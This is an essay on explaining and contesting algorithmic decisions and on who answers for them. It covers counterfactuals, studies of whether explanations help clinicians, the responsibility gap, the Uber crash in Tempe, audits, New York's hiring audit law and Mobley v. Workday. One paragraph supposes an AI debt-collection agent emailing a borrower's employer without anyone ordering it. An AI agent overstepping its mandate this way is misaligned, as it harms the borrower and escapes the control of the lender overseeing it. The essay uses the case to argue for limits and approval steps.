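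A counterfactual has the same weakness. Suppose an applicant learns that she would have got the loan with €10 more a month. If she and someone with that extra €10 deserve the same treatment, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the other person. Sometimes neither decision is wrong, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old who cannot legally sign the contract. Since most models make some mistakes, a lender can admit that its model would wrongly approve a similar applicant and still stand by its refusal.

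Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence of an error in the data. The woman with two missed payments would have been just below the readable model's limit if she had missed only one. If she proves that the second payment arrived on time, the lender has to approve her or admit that it does not trust its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see the data the lender holds about her and try corrected values in the model.

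Disagreement between equally good models, or predictive multiplicity, is another kind of evidence. For any set of inputs there is one correct decision under the lender's cut-off. If 30 per cent of the models would approve an applicant and 70 per cent would refuse her, at least 30 per cent must be wrong about her:

share of models that are wrong ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This gives a minimum chance that the lender's way of building models produces a wrong decision in her case, but not the chance that her refusal is wrong, because the models in error may be the 30 per cent that would have approved her. An even split is a strong reason for a person to review her file, but on its own it is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

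The remaining kind is evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating by a program can produce dated drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant can show that she missed payments because she was in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the lender has no model that includes the hospital stay, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it changes her prospects. She may fail even if she would have repaid. Someone with a hopeless record who later wins the lottery had no evidence of that to offer when applying.

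Huang and Grote set a lower standard, asking for information that would justify a review, whether or not it would justify a reversal. A single counterfactual can meet this standard if it shows that the applicant would have got an interview had she been white, because it reveals a forbidden ground for the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside complaints of this kind.

The right counterfactual is hard to get. Many are true of any refusal, and an employer that chooses which to disclose can choose a harmless one. Testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. If a model approves only white men, a black woman would still be refused if only her race or only her sex were changed. With ten yes/no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to change. People may also need expert knowledge to understand a counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom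 a hospital's model marks as at high risk of chronic fatigue, and who learns that his diet made the difference. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows that vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, and that he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron.

Counterfactuals are an indirect way to find plain errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant, she will notice only if the counterfactual happens to mention that ratio. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The EU's Court of Justice held that Article 15 separately entitles people to see their data and check its accuracy, which may help a refused applicant more than the explanation does.

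Both papers propose letting people ask the model their own questions. Huang and Grote add caseworkers who know the system and can suggest what to ask. This would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by offering a convenient explanation. But someone who can ask enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or learn private facts about others, so companies would have to limit the number of questions. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training rival models and responding to extra evidence would also cost money, but argue that without such information the legal right to contest may be meaningless.

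How well this works depends partly on whether the two sides want the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues assume they do, since a bank gains from lending to people who will repay. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial, because a company that admits an error may lose trust or face a claim for damages. The adversarial assumption is safer when designing a right, because a cooperative lender would correct a proven mistake anyway.

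### Justifying the decision instead

Górski thinks the law should require a justification rather than a technical explanation. A technical explanation describes how the system reached its result, while a justification gives the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. A judge's written reasons do not recount the judge's passing thoughts during the hearing, but they also cannot rely only on an expert's word. Górski argues that a bank should likewise be unable to rely only on a credit agency's score. In earlier studies, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, because they were used to facts and arguments and instead got passages of text with the influential words marked.

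Requiring a justification answers Zerilli and colleagues on their own terms, because machines would have to provide only what courts and officials already do. It also helps applicants contest decisions, since a fact or an argument is easier to dispute than a model's weight. But a justification may have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A lender whose model marked an applicant down for applying at night could still send her a plausible letter citing her debts. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, constrained by logical rules, but the lender would still have to test whether the stated grounds were enough to produce the refusal. If the model is readable, the same few facts can both explain and justify the decision, although the lender still has to defend the rule the model applies.

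### Whether explanations help staff catch errors

One reason to give doctors and officials explanations is to help them notice when a model is wrong. This reason holds only if explanations have that effect in practice, whereas the applicant's claim to an explanation does not depend on such evidence.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this on 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that always suspected pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to also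 see explanations, which were highlighted regions on the X-ray.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, where a working safeguard should have helped most, and the difference was not statistically significant. The uncertainty around that estimate ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. It tested only one type of explanation, highlighted images, in an online survey, and clinicians might look more carefully with a real patient. But highlighted images are a common way to explain a model's reading of medical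 scans, and a hospital that relied on them to expose a biased model would be taking a serious risk.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Most of these experiments used older and weaker systems than today's. Better systems make fewer errors, but people may then be less inclined to look for the ones that remain.

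Explanations can help when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation made the error quick to spot. The explanation made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the answer on their own. A loan officer who sees the dates of two missed payments can look them up in the account within a minute, but highlighting part of an X-ray doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the doctor still has to work out the diagnosis to know whether the highlighted region matters.

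## Who answers when nobody wrote the rule

An explanation may help a refused applicant find a mistake, but somebody also has to answer for that mistake. When the lender used a written rule, the credit committee answered for it. Nobody chose the weights of the trained model, and some philosophers conclude from this that nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. If they are right, whether the applicant still has anyone to turn to depends on what accountability requires.

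### The parts of accountability

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, divides accountability into an actor, a forum that can question it, the account the actor must give, the forum's judgement, and the consequences that may follow. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the same parts apply to a lender.

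These requirements exclude several things that organisations offer instead of accountability. A lender that publishes its model's error rates is transparent, but it has not answered to anyone if no particular body examines them. Consulting borrowers before the launch is participation rather than accountability, which comes after the fact. If a regulator can ask questions but a bad answer can have no consequences, the lender is only supplying information. The forum does not have to punish anyone, or even have the power to do so itself. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties, but they can expose mismanagement, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

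| Part | With the 40 per cent rule | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The committee that approved the rule | The lender, whose staff chose the data, target and cut-off but not the weights |
| Forum | A regulator or court | The same |
| Account | Why the limit is 40 per cent, and how it applied to her | Why the lender chose this target and cut-off, and how the model did in tests |
| Judgement | Whether the limit was reasonable and staff applied it correctly | Whether the lender built and tested the model with enough care |
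| Consequence | A fine, an order to change the rule, a manager's dismissal | The same, but it is harder to tell which employee, if any, was at fault |

The lender's justification for refusing a loan suffers most, because the lender can defend a learned weight only by showing that it fits past loans. A regulator therefore struggles to judge the refusal on its merits and has to judge how the lender produced the model instead. This is still worth doing, because people made the choices in that process and the regulator can ask them to justify those choices.

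### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated these barriers for machine learning. They are based on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so.

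The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. In 1996 it already arose because nobody in a company was in charge of every decision, teams wrote separate parts of a program, and programs relied on other programs and on hardware. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, collect the data, train and compare the models, and monitor the one they choose. Bias can enter with the data and grow when somebody selects the final model. Developers also often start from a model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. A lender, for example, could start by recording who made each choice.

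Nissenbaum's second barrier was the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards for which nobody is at fault. In 1996 this was often just an excuse, but for learned systems it is partly true, because hardly any useful model is right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that was right 94 per cent of the time in tests. If it does as well in use, its developers can say they expected each missed cancer. If it does much worse, they can call the drop a bug and avoid admitting that they tested it badly. But whoever decided that 94 per cent was good enough for patients can answer for that decision.

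IBM warned in a 1979 slide that a computer can never be held accountable (Blog of the APA, 2023). People still blame computers, partly because computers now do jobs once held by people in positions of responsibility. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Machine learning makes blaming the computer more tempting, because developers call their systems intelligent and can also blame chance. For example, changing only the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour detector performs. But releasing one version without checking how much the others differ is still the developer's choice.

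Ownership without liability means claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the licence. Companies that sell learned systems also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Some blame the user. Cooper and colleagues say this has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

These barriers can be weakened. Many researchers insisted that developers look for discrimination by machine-learning systems and correct it, although researchers could have dismissed it as a bug or as an unavoidable result of learning from a biased world. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that expectations can change, though it is better evidence about researchers than about the companies that sell the systems.

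### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame even if a lender keeps perfect records and makes no excuses. With an ordinary product, responsibility follows control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it. With a machine, the operator learns what it will do from the operating manual, which is how the manufacturer hands over control.

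A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes a group of lifts in an office tower that learns by trial and error to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing a meeting costs a great deal of money. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lifts had adjusted their own program to the building's traffic. The argument runs as follows:

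1. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The people who build and operate a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular acts well enough.
3. Therefore, they are not to blame for the harm those acts cause.

The machine cannot be held responsible either, so there is no one to blame. Matthias adds that the responsibility gap will widen, because society needs such machines for tasks that simpler programs cannot handle, such as traffic control and automated diagnosis.

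The first premise is plausible, but it does not say how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. A garage that fits untested brakes is to blame when a customer crashes, even though it did not know which one would. The lender's readable model gave the woman with two missed payments a 31 per cent risk of default. If the model is accurate, about 69 in every 100 people like her would have repaid. The lender cannot tell which ones, but when it sets the cut-off at 15 per cent, it knows it will turn away many people who would have repaid. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it is "not a guarantee against errors". But blame does not require a guarantee, only that the risk was foreseeable and that taking it was unreasonable.

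The second premise applies much better to the lifts than to the lender. The lifts learn while people are riding in them, whereas a typical credit model stops changing once training ends. The lender can test the model on thousands of old applications, run each new application through it before replying, and send doubtful cases to a person. It could also use a readable model, often with little loss of accuracy, so Matthias's claim that society has no alternative does not hold for much of lending. A lender that chooses an opaque network gives up some control voluntarily, so it can hardly use that loss of control as an excuse.

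AI agents put more strain on this premise because they carry out tasks in many steps that they choose themselves. Suppose a lender tells an agent to recover overdue payments, and the agent emails a borrower's employer. Nobody ordered the email, and perhaps nobody thought of it. Matthias anticipated part of this difficulty, noting that agents act out of their creators' sight, so a creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene. But the lender decided which accounts the agent could use, whom it could contact, and whether a person had to approve its messages. An organisation using an agent controls fewer of the individual acts, so it has to exercise control through these limits. Even if the lender could not have foreseen this particular email, it could have foreseen the risk of letting an agent contact anyone.

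Some harms remain for which nobody is at fault. A hospital may choose a diagnostic system carefully, test it on its own patients and monitor it, and the system may still miss a tumour. Matthias is right that it would be unjust to blame the programmer. Such harms predate machine learning, since careful doctors also miss tumours and sensible written lending rules exclude some applicants who would have repaid. Machine learning makes these cases more common and harder to tell apart from negligence, so organisations have good reason to keep evidence of how they chose and tested their systems.

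### Answering without being at fault

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not require blame. The head of a lender can explain a bad refusal, accept a regulator's criticism and put things right without having personally done anything wrong. Cooper and colleagues point out that an organisation or official may have to answer because of its position, its ability to explain or its ability to pay.

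People can also take responsibility voluntarily. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A lender might likewise apologise for a faultless error and compensate the applicant, but it can also decline. The law can remove that choice with strict liability, which makes a party pay for a harm without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour placing it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, so that the victim does not bear the cost of bad luck.

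Another reply is that an organisation can be at fault even when no employee is. The data team may know that the records come from older borrowers, while the sales team knows that the lender is about to offer loans to students. Neither team has both facts, so perhaps neither is to blame when the model misjudges students. The lender is to blame for having no procedure to bring the facts together. Critics object that an organisation feels no guilt and that its shareholders or customers pay the fine. This is a reason to penalise careless managers as well, but not to excuse the organisation, because only it can change its procedures.

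Leaving some gaps open may also be acceptable. Matthias says that if a technician loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay, society blames nobody and shares the cost. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that a gap can even be welcome when people face a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, because handing the choice to a machine may spare them some of the moral burden. Lending is not much like either case. The public agreed through its institutions to pay for space exploration, but a refused applicant bears the loss alone while the lender keeps the savings from automation. If nobody has to answer for the refusal, the lender also has less reason to prevent another.

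### The test car in Tempe

Sometimes blame falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had limited control over the system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back. Two of the three pilots had flown mainly highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. News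 reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish also discusses the first case in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour. A safety driver was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

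| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, then at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a crash |
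| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer |

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one (five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog USA). It rarely checked its recordings of drivers, although people who supervise automation typically have long lapses of attention. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg had crossed illegally and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

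These findings count against treating the crash as a responsibility gap, because the failures that mattered were ordinary decisions about design, staffing and supervision. Investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). Anyone who has driven in a city could have foreseen that people would cross outside crosswalks. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

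The consequences were uneven. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, closed its Arizona test programme, and agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division, but no criminal court required its managers to justify their decisions. The NTSB examined those decisions, but it does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

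The safety driver fits Elish's concept less well than the pilots do. She could have put her phone away, and watching the road was her job, so it was right to blame her. But it was unjust that only she was prosecuted, because others had removed the second person, the automatic braking and most of the supervision that would have made her lapse less dangerous.

Elish's account also explains why some operators escape blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and they appear to have been in control.

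A lender puts a loan officer in a similar position if it has them sign 200 refusals a day that a model has already decided. The officer can fairly answer for those refusals only if they have enough time and information to check each case and the authority to overrule the model. The same applies to an employee who approves an AI agent's actions. According to an article on AIhub, people in such jobs also correct errors continually, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. Managers may therefore trust it more than they should and give the people supervising it even less time.

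### Responsibility along the supply chain

In Tempe, a single company had built the driving system, employed the driver and run the tests. A lender often depends on several other companies. It may buy repayment records from a credit agency and a scoring model from a software firm, which may have built that model on another company's. Each company controls something different and can answer different questions.

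| Organisation | What it controls | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The repayment records | Whether the second payment was really late |
| Model provider | The target, training and tests | Why a second missed payment counts for so much |
| Deployer (the lender) | The choice of model, the cut-off and the handling of complaints | Why it refuses people above 15 per cent, and why it trusts this model |

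This division works well when a single party makes a clear mistake. If the credit agency recorded a punctual payment as late, the agency is at fault, though the lender still has to correct the refusal. The division works badly when harm results from a combination of choices. Companies design pre-trained models for many uses, and Cooper and colleagues note that harmful bias can arise in the gap between that general purpose and a specific application. Suppose the provider tested its model on borrowers of all ages, and the lender uses it only for students. The provider can say it never recommended this use, and the lender can say nobody warned against it. The provider shares the blame if it left the intended use vague, but the lender knew who its customers were and could have tested the model on them.

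The lender may also lack the evidence to answer for its own decisions. Piernot and Jankov (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that EU law increasingly makes clear which organisation is legally required to explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the records to do so. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they may not log the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied to its output. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If an applicant then challenges a refusal, the lender may have no way to establish which version produced it.

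Hospitals have the same problem. Agyei (*Beyond the algorithm*, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which laws apply to a clinical system but nobody has clearly assigned the work of choosing, validating, monitoring and correcting it. Agyei proposes assigning these responsibilities for every stage of a system's life and creating procedures to investigate incidents and compensate patients.

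It is simplest for the applicant if the lender answers for the whole decision and then pursues its suppliers. She has no contract with the software firm and may not know it exists, whereas the lender chose the firm and can require access to records, notice of updates and help with complaints as conditions of the purchase. A small lender may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider, which is a reason to impose legal duties on providers directly. But a lender that cannot find out how a product reached its decisions can still choose not to use that product to refuse people.

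## Records, audits and liability

Suppose a regulator learns that a lender refuses an unusual number of young applicants. To judge the lender's conduct, the regulator needs to know what data the model learned from, how it performed in tests, and what happened in the disputed cases. This is possible only if someone kept records before anyone complained. An auditor may then have to check the records, and a court may have to decide who pays.

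### Documents and logs

In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those that electronics makers supply with their components. The people who collected the data write down how they did it, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the collection, and whether the data concern people. Engineers read the datasheet before training a model, and auditors read it afterwards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gives the example of an imaginary company that builds a smile detector from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The dataset looks fairly balanced between men and women, but 78 per cent of the people in it are 45 or younger. A lender's datasheet might show that few past borrowers were under 25, but it would not show whether a particular payment was really late or how the finished model treats young applicants.

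Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe the finished model. The provider states what the model is for, what assumptions went into building it, and how well it works for different groups. The main reader is the deployer, which has to decide whether the model suits its purpose. In the smile detector's card, the company notes that users might mistake a smile for a sign of happiness. But a provider measures performance on its own test data, which may not represent the deployer's applicants. The card also covers only one version of the model, so it goes out of date when the provider releases another.

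A regulator needs an event log to find out what happened to one applicant. A useful log records the time, inputs, model version, score, cut-off and any changes staff made. Complaints staff and courts can use it to reconstruct a decision and rerun it with corrected data. The log can also show that a human review was only a formality, for instance if a loan officer confirmed refusals every ten seconds. But it does not show whether the inputs were true or the model's rule was justified, and it has no entry for people who gave up before applying.

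The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit or rank job applicants. Providers must build systems that record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If an applicant discovers an error only when she next needs a loan, the logs may already have been deleted. Providers must also design their systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

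None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as credit and hiring start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products with their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The late standards are a reasonable excuse for delaying duties such as accuracy testing, where a company may not know what level is good enough, but a weaker excuse for delaying logs, which a lender can keep without a standard.

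### Auditing from the inside

Records help only if someone examines them. A company's own auditors can see its training data, its earlier models and the staff who built them, while outsiders can usually test only the outputs. Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages and illustrate them with two imaginary projects: a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

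| Stage | What the auditors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | A bad smile detector annoys customers, but a bad screening tool can break up a family or leave a child in danger |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and list possible failures | The booth may not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures with different norms about smiling |
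| Collecting documents | Gather datasheets, model cards and design papers, and note what is missing | The datasheet shows that the training photographs include few older people |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity | Auditors run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on what to change | The company retrains the smile detector on more varied faces, and may cancel the screening tool |

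The auditors keep everything in a design history file, an idea borrowed from medicine, where American law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of development. Managers and engineers read the resulting report, and the company can also give the documents to outside auditors. The main advantage of an internal audit is that it takes place before launch, when the company can still cancel the project. Outside auditors typically arrive after a system has affected people.

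An internal audit cannot show that the remaining differences between groups are acceptable. Suppose auditors find that a credit model refuses 12 per cent of the young applicants who would have repaid and 9 per cent of the older ones. Safety engineers usually have a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established one for gaps like this. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management, so an outsider has little reason to trust a favourable report without seeing the audit file.

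Companies do more to test and document their AI systems than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. In early studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness. Some found biases by accident, and some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for problems. Studies published since 2023 more often describe established testing procedures and specialist staff. A few companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

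The review also found that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to carry it out. Documentation standards varied between teams, it was often unclear who had to maintain the records, and developers feared that the work would become a compliance exercise. Most of the evidence for progress is what developers told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work in their usual setting, and two ran controlled experiments. The studies are better evidence that companies have adopted procedures than that the procedures make systems fairer.

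### Naming companies in public

Face analysis provides better evidence that an audit can change a product. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this difference.

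The audit named the companies, and all three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up | Error for everyone, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
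| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The companies named in Gender Shades made large improvements soon after the publicity. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, were selling products with a similar gap, which suggests that companies respond mainly when an audit names them. But nobody had tested these two before, so it is unclear whether they had improved too. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their programs to similar ones. The test covered only one task, so it does not show whether the programs worked equally well for other purposes, or whether anyone should have been using them.

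An outside audit of this kind needs very little cooperation. Anyone could buy access to the programs, and the researchers knew the correct answer for each photograph. A lender's model is much harder to test from outside, because a researcher cannot submit thousands of invented loan applications or find out which refused applicants would have repaid. Auditing such a system usually requires the company's consent or a law.

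### New York's audit law

New York City has such a law for hiring. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. The central figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

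impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

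Applicants, journalists and regulators can read the published summary, but they can learn little from the ratio about whether the tool is fair. The ratio is not adjusted for qualifications, so a low one may come from a biased tool or from a real difference between the groups of applicants. A tool that picks people at random can also produce a ratio of 1. The law does not require the audit to cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although the figure could help someone bring a claim under other laws.

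For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer that gives recruiters the final say can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published neither document is exempt or ignoring its duty.

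The city was not finding out about violations either. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation. But in December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Most candidates cannot know that a tool screened them, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

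The face-analysis companies changed their products after researchers named them and published their error rates, even though no fine was involved. New York's employers could in theory be fined, but one that published nothing was unlikely to be noticed. An audit law probably needs a public register of the tools in use, so that missing reports are visible, and an enforcer that does not wait for complaints.

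### Suing the provider

If records and audits fail to prevent a harm, the person affected can try to sue. The most closely watched case about a learned system is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations, some of which use it to score or sort applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. His claims rest on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without good justification, even unintentionally. Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing that theory. Such claims therefore now depend more on private plaintiffs.

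Workday says that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Mobley could plausibly argue otherwise. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the court accepted that employers may have delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates, which would make the company their agent. Mobley had received rejections in the middle of the night, which suggested that no person had read his applications. The National Law Review reports that the court saw no meaningful distinction between software and human decision-makers, since employers could otherwise evade the law by using software to discriminate. The court added that many software suppliers are not agents, because employers have not delegated any such function to them.

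In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law. She held that a provider acting for an employer is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact (Mealey's, 2026, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*). These rulings let the case continue, but no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

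The plaintiffs have struggled to get the evidence that would settle this. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of their bias testing to gain the same protection. A company that follows this advice can advertise its audit while keeping the results secret, which defeats much of the purpose of auditing as a form of accountability.

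The judge also refused to make Workday produce data about its customers' applicants, because its contracts say that the customers own the data. Some customers the plaintiffs approached told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame for the lack of evidence. In a January 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they had demanded no documents from employers in the three months since receiving Workday's customer list.

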